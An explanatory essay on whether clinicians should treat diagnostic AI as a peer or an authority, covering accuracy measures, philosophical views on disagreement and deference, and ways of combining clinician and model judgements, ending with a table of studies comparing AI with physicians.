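# Diagnostic AI as Peer or Authority: How Clinicians Relate to Decision Support

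## Diagnostic AI, decision support, and what peer and authority mean

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's scans, test results or medical record to estimate whether the patient has a disease or is likely to develop one. Hospitals mostly use it as decision support, which means the software gives a clinician a finding, a score or a forecast, and the clinician makes the final decision. This doesn't settle how much the software's result should count when the clinician disagrees with it.

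BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an ordinary case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision to forgo a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient is diagnosed late and the endocrinologist faces a legal problem.

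Philosophers and doctors have mostly approached such cases by comparing the software with people and tools clinicians already work with, such as a colleague, a better-informed specialist or a laboratory instrument. The right comparison depends on what the software produces, how accurate it is, and whether the clinician can check the result.

### What a model produces

Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, explain how developers build such a model, using the example of a hospital that wants to predict heart attacks. The developers collect past patients' records, including whether each patient had a heart attack within a year. The model starts with random settings, called parameters, and makes a prediction for every patient. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the parameters, repeating this until the predictions fit the records well. Nobody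 writes medical rules for the model. The developers then have to find out whether it also predicts well for patients outside the data.

Diagnostic software usually produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1, rather than a diagnosis. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the software flags every patient who scores above it. Using the same threshold for everyone can still treat patients differently. In a fictional example from the same paper, a hospital moves patients to intensive care once their risk score crosses a threshold, and women are sicker than men, on average, when they reach it.

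Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, distinguish the algorithmic decision (the score or classification) from the final decision (the diagnosis or treatment recommendation). In autonomous diagnosis the two are the same, because no clinician judges the case. In decision support, the score is one influence on a clinician, who may still disagree with it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality gives the example of TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that runs inside the electronic health record. Clinicians who worked with TREWS saw its role as supporting.

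The line between peer and authority is less clear than the definitions suggest. Software can screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and refer the suspicious ones to a specialist, which Grote and Keeling call triage. The specialist makes the final decision for every patient the software refers, but patients it misses never reach the specialist, so the software's decision is final for them. Grote and Keeling also describe an auditing arrangement, in which the clinician diagnoses first and the software raises a flag only if that diagnosis is missing from its own list of plausible ones. The clinician sees every patient in this arrangement, and the software can only prompt a second look.

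### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. So the model classifies 890 of 1,000 patients correctly, but more than half of its flags are false alarms.

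Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 patients are sick, as might happen in screening, the model flags 8 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so about 7% of its flags are correct. A clinician who knows only that the model has "90% specificity" could badly misjudge what a flag means. Grote and Keeling point out that prevalence also matters for fairness. If a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model whose flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups must have different error rates in them.

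Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick people but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under the curve summarizes it as the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every sick patient above every healthy one.

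The area under the curve summarises a model's performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the model performs at the threshold a hospital uses. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely used in US hospitals, on 38,455 hospitalisations in one health system. The area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic, the vendor, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold in use, sensitivity was 33%, so the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

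Different measures can also give different impressions of the same forecasts. In *When Performance is not Enough* (2022), physicians with a model's help predicted which patients would have an infection within 90 days. Half of their positive predictions were correct, but they caught only about 37% of the infections.

Agreement with doctors is a separate measure. IBM publicised agreement as high as 96% between its Watson for Oncology system and a panel of cancer specialists on lung cancer cases. A later Korean study of colon cancer found strict agreement in 48.9% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable because the cancers differ, and neither shows who was right when the system and the doctors disagreed.

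### Peers, authorities and preemption

An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you to be right on a question ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The everyday medical example is a colleague's second opinion. Two radiologists with similar training look at the same chest X-ray, and only one sees a shadow. Neither can dismiss the other as less skilled, so the disagreement is a reason to look again. Whether two people are peers depends on the question, and the same two radiologists might be far from equally reliable on an X-ray of a child's hip.

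Philosophers often require more of a peer than an equal chance of being right. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, note that the usual criteria include intelligence and freedom from bias, which are hard to apply to software without misdescribing it. Accuracy studies can test only the narrower criterion, an equal record on the same task.

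An epistemic authority is a source so much more reliable than you on a question that you have reason to adopt its answer. A doctor is one for most patients, and a laboratory assay (a test that measures a substance in a sample) plays much the same role for the doctor. A clinician cannot see how much potassium is in a patient's blood, so she sends a sample to the laboratory and writes down the result.

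Preemption is the stronger thesis that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, not merely be added to them. Joseph Raz developed it for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient has pneumonia, and a model puts the probability at 40%. For peers, Grote and Keeling suggest adding the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which here gives 55%. Under preemption, a clinician who treats the model as an authority would adopt its 40% and set aside their own estimate.

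Preemption still allows a clinician to question whether the source is working. If a potassium result is implausibly high, she may suspect that blood cells burst in the tube and ask for a fresh sample, but she will not average the laboratory's figure with her own guess.

Deference means adopting the model's verdict over one's own. Whether clinicians defer is a separate question from whether they should, because people can defer, or decline to, for poor reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine even when it is known to be more accurate.

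Clinicians do not necessarily want decision support software to be an authority. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* asked obstetricians and midwives about software that interprets cardiotocography, the recording of a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions. Treating the software as an authority would mean being ready to change one's belief on the basis of its output alone. The participants instead wanted to take its output into account, if it proved reliable, and make the decision themselves.

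How doctors relate to a system also depends on the job it does. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, distinguish software that does the work of equipment from software that does the work of an expert. A system that makes a doctor slow down during a colonoscopy works like a sophisticated stopwatch. One that points out polyps does what a skilled endoscopist does, and the doctor has to weigh its finding against her own. Genin and Grote think it much less plausible that doctors would feel competitive towards the first kind of system.

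### Two sources of asymmetry

Most of the literature uses the terms "peer" and "authority". "Symmetric" and "asymmetric" are convenient labels for the relationships these terms describe. The relationship is symmetric when clinician and model do the same task about equally well and each can check the other. It is asymmetric when the model is much more accurate, or when the clinician cannot check its result at the time. Authors who use these labels tend to mean something different. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, write of a symmetry in the burden of proof, and Pozzi and colleagues write of an asymmetry in responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) comes closest to the usage here, describing "new forms of epistemic asymmetry" that arise as clinicians and patients come to depend on AI for what they know.

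Two things can make the relationship asymmetric, and discussions often treat them as one. The first is an accuracy gap, where the model does the same task as the clinician but does it better. *A Deep Learning System for Rapid and Accurate Warning* (2024) reports such a gap for acute aortic syndrome, a group of emergencies in which the wall of the body's main artery is damaged. The task was to detect it on CT scans taken without contrast dye, where it is hard to see. All 11 radiologists in the study performed worse than the model alone, even when they had its help.

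Such findings need careful interpretation because each holds for a particular test. Genin and Grote note that the clinicians often see only the image, without the history and records they would have at work, and that the typical study compares the model with very few clinicians (the median is four). They also cite a randomised trial in which an AI system for childhood cataracts was less accurate than senior consultants, although an earlier study had reported an advantage for the AI.

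The other source is an access gap, which means the clinician cannot verify the result when she has to act on it. Forecasts are the clearest case. If a model gives an eye a 30% chance of developing a disease within six months, no examination today can confirm the figure. Waiting does not help much either, since a 30% forecast is compatible with both outcomes. Checking the figure requires following many patients with that score to see whether about three in ten develop the disease. Treatment complicates even this, because a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the disease that would have confirmed it.

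The access gap would remain even if clinicians could see how a complex model gets from its input to its output. A forecast from a formula that anyone can read still concerns an event that has not happened, whereas a radiologist can look at a spot on a scan even if the model that circled it is opaque. Opacity is still a real handicap, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that it undermines clinicians' ability to test outputs against their own knowledge and experience.

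The aortic study contains both situations. In one patient, the radiologists could see the damage with the model's help and revised their diagnosis. The model did better than they had, but they could still check its finding. In another patient, the model gave a very high probability and marked the lesion, but the radiologists still did not think the patient had the condition, and they could not settle the question by looking at the image.

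The infection study has both gaps in a different form. Physicians and the model forecast the same 90-day outcome. The model ranked patients more accurately than the physicians did, but nobody could verify a prediction on the day it was made.

Only an accuracy gap, if it is real, gives a clinician some reason to defer to the system. An access gap takes away her usual means of catching a mistake, and the Epic Sepsis Model shows that a warning can be both hard to check at the bedside and poor. When she can't check a single case, she can instead use a record of the system's performance on many earlier ones, preferably compiled by someone other than the vendor.

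Most of the evidence on these questions comes from three areas of medicine. In mammography, a model assesses the same breast X-rays as the radiologists and can act as one of the two readers that many screening programmes use. In kidney medicine, models predict which patients will have a sudden kidney injury or develop kidney failure. In age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, a model from the AI company DeepMind predicts whether an eye will develop the more aggressive "wet" form within six months. Grote and Keeling report that it did so more accurately than most experts.

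There are three main views of how clinicians should treat diagnostic AI models. The first treats the model as a peer reader, so the clinician should re-examine the case when the model disagrees. The second holds that clinicians should defer to a model that is more accurate than they are. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) describes scholars who argue that AI's accuracy creates an obligation to rely on it, but rejects their conclusion. The third treats the model as an instrument and leaves authority with the clinician. Hirmiz (2024) takes a similar view in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, arguing that assistive AI is not the clinician's superior, inferior or peer, and calling it an "epistemic nudge".

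## The view that the model is a peer reader

On the peer view, a clinician should treat a disagreement with an equally accurate model as she would treat one with an equally good colleague. Philosophers have tried to work out how much such a disagreement should change her opinion, mostly using examples that don't involve computers.

### Giving a peer equal weight

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) describes two friends who watch a horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. Before the race, each thought that if they disagreed, they would be equally likely to be mistaken. Elga argues that each should now give their own answer a 50% chance of being right. He calls this the equal weight view.

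To see why, suppose you gave yourself a 70% chance of being right whenever you disagreed with your friend. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 and conclude that you were the better judge, without learning the result of a single race. Elga thinks this is absurd. A radiologist who assumed that the model was probably wrong whenever it contradicted her would likewise slowly become convinced that she outperformed it, without seeing a single biopsy result.

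*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two doctors in the same practice who examine a seriously ill patient and consider two explanations for his symptoms. One doctor is 65% confident in theory A, which is simpler. The other is 65% confident in theory B, which fits the data a little better. If A is true, the patient needs an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor cannot order that treatment because of her own 65% while accepting that her colleague's estimate is just as well supported. Unless she has a reason to think her colleague weighed the evidence badly, she should move towards the colleague's estimate.

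A reason to dismiss a peer's answer has to be independent of the reasoning in dispute. Christensen imagines two diners, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out their share of a restaurant bill as $43 and $45. Neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from their own. But if one of them had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other could dismiss that answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. For the same reason, a clinician could dismiss a model's answer if it reported a hip fracture on a hand X-ray.

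In Elga's full version of the equal weight view, your confidence that you are right should match what you would have expected beforehand for a disagreement in those circumstances, which is not always 50%. If you knew that your friend could not think clearly in hot weather, and would have given yourself an 80% chance of being right in a hot-weather disagreement, your confidence should be 80%. The same rule covers advisors who are better or worse than you.

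The circumstances matter a great deal in screening, where disease is rare. Suppose a radiologist and a model each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, make their errors independently, and read the scans of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer. On average, the radiologist will clear about 91 people whom the model flags, and only about 2 of them will have cancer. The model's flag is therefore correct about 2% of the time in these disagreements. If the radiologist flags and the model clears, the figure is the same. Although the two are peers, whoever clears the scan is nearly always right, because so few people have the disease. A 2% chance of cancer may still justify another look, since a missed cancer does far more harm than a few minutes of extra reading.

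### Kelly's reply

Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose they study the same evidence, and one becomes 80% confident of a hypothesis and the other 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But if the evidence supports 20%, the person who read it correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. In another example, the evidence supports 30%, but both people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They split the difference at 80%, which is reasonable under the equal weight view.

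In Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, the right answer depends on the original evidence as well as the two opinions. He accepts that the opinions alone determine the answer when people have no other evidence. For example, if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour their own.

Kelly's reply is therefore strongest when a clinician can re-examine the evidence. A radiologist can look again at a spot the model marked, and she should give some weight to what she sees. When a model makes a forecast from thousands of entries in a patient's record, a clinician may be unable to weigh the evidence herself, so her position is closer to that of the thermometer owners.

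A clinician who misreads the evidence usually feels as sure as one who reads it correctly, so a hospital cannot usefully tell its staff to stand firm only when they are right. It can tell them to look at the evidence again, which is sensible on either view.

The philosophical dispute is still open. An early draft of *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes the reception of views like Elga's as largely negative. The later version argues that such views probably follow if evidence of our own fallibility should affect our beliefs at all, but leaves open whether such evidence should.

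### Four ways to combine a clinician and an algorithm

In Grote and Keeling's peer model, the clinician and the algorithm answer the same question, and someone has to balance their answers. One way is to pool their probabilities, as in the pneumonia example, where 70% and 40% gave 55%. The other is to use the algorithm as a second opinion. If it agrees with the clinician, she goes ahead with more confidence. If it disagrees, she weighs the case for and against each recommendation and chooses the stronger one. Grote and Keeling point out that studies that test algorithms against doctors already rest on the assumption that the two do the same job.

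Their triage and auditing models arrange the work differently.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What happens in a disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer, pooled | Each judges separately | The combined probability guides which diagnoses to pursue | The two probabilities may not mean the same thing |
| Peer, second opinion | Each judges separately | The clinician weighs the case for each answer | Clinicians may follow wrong advice |
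| Triage | Algorithm | The specialist can disagree only about patients the algorithm refers | Missed patients never reach the specialist, and a referral may bias her |
| Auditing | Clinician | The algorithm's flag prompts a second look | Supervision can become interference |

Auditing can also work across many patients. For example, an algorithm might show a cardiologist that she often misreads the heart tracings of patients who use cocaine. She could then take more care with those patients without having to settle any particular disagreement.

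Grote and Keeling think the peer model is not always the best choice. They would divide the work in whatever way produces the best results for patients, counting satisfaction and fairness as well as health. They worry that clinicians rely too heavily on algorithmic advice, and that an algorithm that ranks treatments may leave out what the patient values. They also use an example to argue that the peer model is less accurate than the alternatives.

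### Does averaging give 80%?

Grote and Keeling give an example, based on a real system but with invented figures, in which a clinician and an algorithm judge knee pain from X-rays. The clinician is right for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and the algorithm's rates are the reverse. If the clinician mostly defers to the algorithm, Black patients get more accurate diagnoses than white patients. Grote and Keeling calculate that averaging the two scores would give 80% accuracy for both groups, which is fair but lower than it could be.

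Dividing the work between the clinician and the algorithm could give 90% for both Black and white patients. The crudest way is to send Black patients to the algorithm and white patients to the clinician, which Grote and Keeling reject as degrading. In a better version, the clinician and the algorithm both read every X-ray, and the clinician defers when her confidence is low and the algorithm's is high.

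However, 80% is the accuracy of picking one of the two readers at random, and averaging generally gives a different figure. Suppose there are 100 Black patients and the two readers make their errors independently.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 63 | 7 |
| Clinician wrong | 27 | 3 |

If the question has only two possible answers, the clinician and the algorithm agree on 66 patients and disagree on 34. Tossing a coin in each disagreement gets 17 of the 34 right, for a total of 80, compared with 90 for following the algorithm every time.

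Averaging the two readers' scores can do better than a coin toss because the scores reflect how confident each reader is. Suppose that on these patients the clinician's confidence in her verdict is always 70%, the algorithm's confidence is always 90%, and each is right that often. If she puts the chance of severe pain at 70% and the algorithm's estimate is 10%, the average is 40%, so the pooled verdict is the algorithm's. The same happens in every disagreement, so averaging gets 90 patients right. For white patients, the clinician is the more confident reader, so the average follows her verdict and accuracy is again 90%.

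Averaging then does as well as dividing the labour. It requires the readers to be well calibrated, meaning that when they are 90% confident, they are right nine times in ten. But Grote and Keeling make the same assumption when they calculate 90% for their preferred arrangement.

Pooling can be more accurate than either reader alone if their confidence varies from patient to patient. For example, the algorithm could get its 90% by being certain and correct about 80 patients and guessing, at 50%, on the other 20. The average then matches the algorithm's answer for the 80 and the clinician's for the 20. She gets about 14 of those 20 right, which brings the total to about 94 out of 100.

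Poor calibration can undo all of this. Suppose the algorithm reports 95% confidence for every white patient but is right for only 70% of them, while the clinician is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Because the algorithm is more confident, its answer is used in every disagreement, and the pooled accuracy falls to 70%. A hospital that knows each reader's record can weight the readers unequally, but it has to collect that record for each group of patients.

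Averaging has another limitation, which Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, describe. An average can never be higher than the higher of the two estimates, even when each reader has evidence that supports the other's conclusion. They propose multiplying the estimates instead. If the readers give probabilities *p* and *q*, the combined probability is

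*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

Under one rule for combining opinions, two readers who are each 80% confident would reach 94% together. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes this rule, when applied to opinions about objective chance, as in effect adding the other person's evidence to your own. If a radiologist and a model have examined the same image, the rule may count the same evidence twice.

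The simple formula also works badly for rare diseases because it starts from even odds. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and two readers with separate evidence each raise the same patient's probability to 10%. The formula gives about 1%, although both readers found reasons for concern. Correcting for the 1% starting point gives 55%. Easwaran and colleagues offer the formula as a shortcut and provide modified versions for people who share background knowledge.

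### When the model cannot explain itself

In one case from the medical ethics literature, a clinician is 80% confident that a patient has a particular skin disease, while an algorithm diagnoses a different one with similar confidence. Under the equal weight view, she should consider the two diagnoses about equally likely, though some ethicists interpret the view as requiring her to defer to the algorithm. She would still have to decide what to do for the patient.

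The two confidence figures may also mean different things. Neural networks, the kind of model behind most image-reading software, are often overconfident, and people's stated confidence can be a poor guide to how often they are right. The algorithm may mark the part of the image that influenced its result without explaining why that part suggests one disease rather than the other. The clinician could wake a senior colleague, who might reasonably ask why she was calling when the algorithm had given a clear answer.

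She may also be thinking about blame. If she overrides the algorithm and is wrong, others can accuse her of ignoring evidence, whereas she has a ready justification if she follows it and is wrong. She could therefore defer to protect herself, even when she has no more reason to trust the algorithm's answer than her own.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a disagreement between a clinician and a diagnostic model is not a disagreement between peers. Doctors who disagree can give each other reasons, and one may persuade the other or both may decide they need more tests. A clinician can give a model her reasons, but they will not change its result the way they might change a colleague's mind. If she adjusts its settings until the result looks sensible, she is only confirming what she already believed.

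Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation tools solve the problem. Such tools can list the features that most affected a result, but the clinician has to use her own medical assumptions to turn the list into an argument. She remains responsible for the decision, but can neither confirm the model's diagnosis nor properly explain why she rejects it.

They propose a "rule of disagreement". The clinician makes her own diagnosis first, and a second physician has to examine the case only if the model's diagnosis contradicts hers. Breast screening programmes that use arbitration already do something similar when two human readers disagree. The rule keeps responsibility with people who can give reasons, and it saves a second physician's time whenever the two diagnoses agree.

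Kempt and Nagel admit that the rule is slower than letting the model go first and that it cannot help where there are no doctors. They think the need for care in such places outweighs their concerns about responsibility.

Their argument about reasons is less convincing against the peer view. Elga's friends at the racetrack had no reasons to exchange beyond what each of them saw, and they should still lose confidence when they disagree. In an even closer case from Christensen, two people can "see" with equally high accuracy whether an eight-digit number is prime, but cannot say how. If they disagree, each should be less sure. So a disagreement can count as evidence even if neither side can explain its judgment. The clinician does lose a way to settle the disagreement, but the second physician provides one.

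### Whether agreement needs checking too

Jongsma and Sand object that Kempt and Nagel ask too little when the clinician and the model agree. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out only by discussing it. A clinician cannot have that discussion with an opaque model, so she also has to justify treating its result as confirmation. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule should also require another physician when the clinician and the model agree. Every case would then need two doctors and a model, and diagnosis would take longer than before. They see this as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

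Agreement can mislead, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs another physician. In the example of 100 patients, the clinician and the algorithm agreed on 66 and were both wrong about 3 of them, or roughly 5%. In the 34 disagreements, the clinician was wrong 27 times. Sending only the disagreements to a second physician would focus her time on the patients most likely to benefit. A hospital could check a sample of the agreements and use the results to justify relying on the rest.

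But the 5% figure assumes that the clinician and the model make errors independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A model that learned from doctors' diagnoses may repeat their mistakes, and a clinician who sees the model's answer before deciding may repeat its mistakes. The more errors the two share, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a diagnosis is correct, and the more agreements a hospital should check.

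### Meaningful disagreement

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, give the model a role closer to a peer's. They distinguish three kinds of conflict through the example of a physician who assesses three patients for breast cancer and uses a model as a second opinion. For one patient, the conflict arises because the physician copies down the wrong treatment history. For another, the model malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting very late-stage cancer in someone with no complaints. For the last, the model finds early cancer and the physician finds none, but she can see how the model might have reached its result. They call only this last conflict a meaningful disagreement.

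The distinction is useful because a mistake or malfunction has a straightforward remedy: find the error and correct it. However, the physician often doesn't know at the time which kind of conflict she is facing, because a malfunction that produces a plausible result looks the same as a meaningful disagreement. Asking whether she can make sense of the model's result may not help much, since such interpretations, as Kempt and Nagel warned, draw on her own assumptions.

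Kempt and colleagues also worry that some physicians who expect the model to contradict them may avoid suggesting rare diseases for fear of being wrong, while others may wait for the model's answer and adjust their own to match. Either way, the hospital loses the independent judgement that makes a second opinion useful.

When the physician and the model meaningfully disagree, she should take its diagnosis seriously and have reasons if she rejects it, as she would with a colleague's. But she can make the final decision herself, which Kempt and colleagues call a "prerogative to be wrong". They base this on her moral responsibility for the patient, not on her knowing more than the model, so on their account she could keep the final say even if the model were right more often than she was in such disagreements.

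## The view that a more accurate model should be deferred to

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), start from the principle that a doctor who knows of a source more accurate and reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and adjust her verdict to match. This principle makes a physician's "prerogative to be wrong" hard to justify. Doctors already defer to one another in this way. A GP who thinks a mole is harmless changes her mind when a dermatologist diagnoses melanoma, and she would be a worse doctor if she insisted on her own reading.

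### From accuracy to obligation

Bjerring and Busch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will come to outperform doctors at some medical tasks.
2. A doctor who knows of a better source on a question should align her verdict with it.
3. So doctors will have an obligation to align their verdicts with those systems.
4. Many of the systems will be black boxes, which means doctors cannot meaningfully understand how they reach their results.
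5. Patient-centred medicine asks doctor and patient to share information and reason together about what to do, and a doctor cannot fully do this with a verdict she doesn't understand.
6. So doctors who meet the obligation will find it harder to practise patient-centred medicine.

The obligation in step 3 is prima facie, meaning that something more important can outweigh it. Bjerring and Busch therefore describe a conflict between two duties rather than simply recommending deference.

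Suppose a model recommends removing a patient's whole breast when her surgeon would have removed only the tumour. If the patient asks why, the surgeon can say that the model has a better record than her own, but may not know what about this tumour calls for the larger operation. If the patient would accept a slightly higher risk of the cancer returning in order to keep her breast, the surgeon can't tell her whether the recommendation already accounts for that preference.

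Step 5 is the easiest to question. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works, yet they can still discuss its benefits and side effects with patients. A black box that gave reliable odds of recurrence for each operation would let the surgeon and her patient have most of the conversation they need. The conflict is much greater when a model gives only a recommendation.

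A clinician can also defer to a model on diagnosis but not on treatment. A surgeon, for example, can accept its judgment about whether a lump is malignant and still decide with the patient what to do about it. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but want doctors to remain accountable for treatment decisions.

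Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, agrees that doctors would have to defer to models that surpassed them, and points out that the hoped-for benefits depend on this, since a model can prevent a doctor's mistakes only if she sometimes changes her answer because of it. But Hatherley thinks patients would lose a kind of trust that involves goodwill and responsibility, which a model doesn't have. This trust is different from reliance. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, but he doesn't trust her in the way a chronically ill man trusts his GP of 15 years. Losing that trust would be a real loss for patients, but it gives the doctor no reason to think her own diagnosis is correct.

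### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Bjerring and Busch's principle leaves open what a doctor should do with her own reasons once she has the model's output. Under preemption, as Zagzebski defends it, the doctor sets them aside. Keren defends a related account, in which part of trusting a speaker is having a reason not to weigh the evidence yourself. For example, if you ask a friend whether the stove is off and then go back to check, you haven't really taken her word for it.

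The main argument for preemption is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will match its track record by adopting its answer every time. Mixing in your own opinion risks lowering your accuracy towards what it would be without the source.

That risk is not always present. In the knee pain example, averaging the predictions of a 70% accurate clinician and a 90% accurate algorithm could produce 94% accuracy, because her confidence was well calibrated and she knew something about the patients for whom the algorithm's predictions were little more than guesses. The track-record argument is therefore strongest when the clinician has little information that the model lacks, or when nobody knows how far to trust her confidence.

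Lackey, Jäger, Dormandy and others defend a total evidence view of authority, on which an authority's opinion is a strong reason to believe something, but you add it to the reasons you already have. Kelly's view of peer disagreement has the same name and also holds that your original evidence continues to count. Lackey worries that people who set their own reasons aside have no way to notice when an authority is corrupt or badly mistaken, and she would treat experts as advisers.

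Defenders of preemption can answer that their view allows people to check whether a source is working, but evidence about the source is often also evidence about the patient. A clinician may doubt a high potassium result because the patient feels well and has a normal ECG. Those are reasons to suspect a spoiled sample, but they are also reasons to think that the potassium is normal, and under preemption she is supposed to set those reasons aside.

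In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be authorities. On his functional account, a source is an authority if it is better placed than you to provide reliable knowledge. Some philosophers would object that software cannot be an authority, because an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), agrees with Hauswald and argues that AI systems already seem to function as authorities, which is evidence against definitions that require beliefs.

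Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI. A model with an impressive record may lack information that a clinician has, and its record may lead her to assume that it has taken that information into account. A human expert who is wrong may hesitate or contradict herself, while a model's output can look the same whether it is right or wrong. Lange is also concerned that a clinician who replaces her own reasoning with an opaque output no longer has any medical basis for what she believes.

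This last concern seems overstated. If a model is right about nine in ten scans like this one, clinicians have a good reason to believe it, and they believe laboratory results for much the same reason. The lack of warning signs is more serious, but it is a problem for any view that relies on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, including Lange's own.

Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI system that has earned the status of an authority, and withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

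- The question falls outside the area in which developers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems have earned deference. Narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

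### A clinician who knows something the model doesn't

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. A well-validated model uses her medical record to estimate a 3% chance that she has a blood clot in her lungs, which is low enough under the hospital's rules to send her home without a scan. While examining her, the physician notices that one calf is swollen, and the woman mentions that she got off a 14-hour flight yesterday, but neither fact is in her record.

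If preemption covers every reason the physician has, she must stay at 3%. Few people would want their own doctor to do this. But in Raz's original version, an authority's directive replaces only some of a person's reasons, essentially those the authority was supposed to have taken into account. The model could not take the calf or the flight into account, so on this version the physician can use them.

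On the total evidence view, she starts from the model's 3% and adds what she has learned. Suppose these two facts together are six times as common in patients with a clot as in otherwise similar patients without one. Her estimate rises to about 16%, and she orders the scan. The new facts fall under the fourth exception to Lange's rule, so she can enter them into the model and ask for a new estimate, or weigh them against the estimate she has.

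Now suppose the physician has no new facts but is worried by the woman's fast heart rate, which is in the record, and thinks it matters more than the model's estimate suggests.

| View | Swollen calf, missing from the record | Fast heart rate, already in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of all her reasons | Stay at 3% | Stay at 3% |
| Preemption of reasons the model used | Reconsider | Stay at 3% |
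| Total evidence | Add it to the model's estimate | Her own reading still counts for something |
| Lange's rule | Reconsider | Stay at 3%, unless another exception applies |

Lange presents his rule as a total evidence view, but here it gives the same advice as the limited version of preemption. The two views still differ on evidence that the physician and the model share. Even on the total evidence view, raising the 3% because of the heart rate would count the same fact twice, so the physician should change the estimate only if she has reason to think that the model handles heart rates badly.

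The fourth exception could also become very broad. If a model uses only the medical record, almost anything a physician notices in the room is information the model lacks, including a vague impression that the woman looks ill. Whether such impressions should override the model depends on how often they are right.

### The case for AI without a physician

In an August 2026 opinion article in JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla went further than the philosophers. They argued that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

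The argument covers five cognitive tasks and relies mostly on studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) give the main results. AMIE is a conversational system from Google, and MAI-DxO is a diagnostic system from Microsoft.

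| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | AMIE in 159 simulated consultations; favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | ChatGPT o3 on 377 complex cases; correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | MAI-DxO on 56 difficult cases with an $8,000 budget | Correct about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | Worked without colleagues, books or internet |
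| Choosing treatment | AMIE in simulated consultations; appropriate treatment prescribed | 90% | 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | Voice-based AI adjusting insulin in a randomised trial; median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

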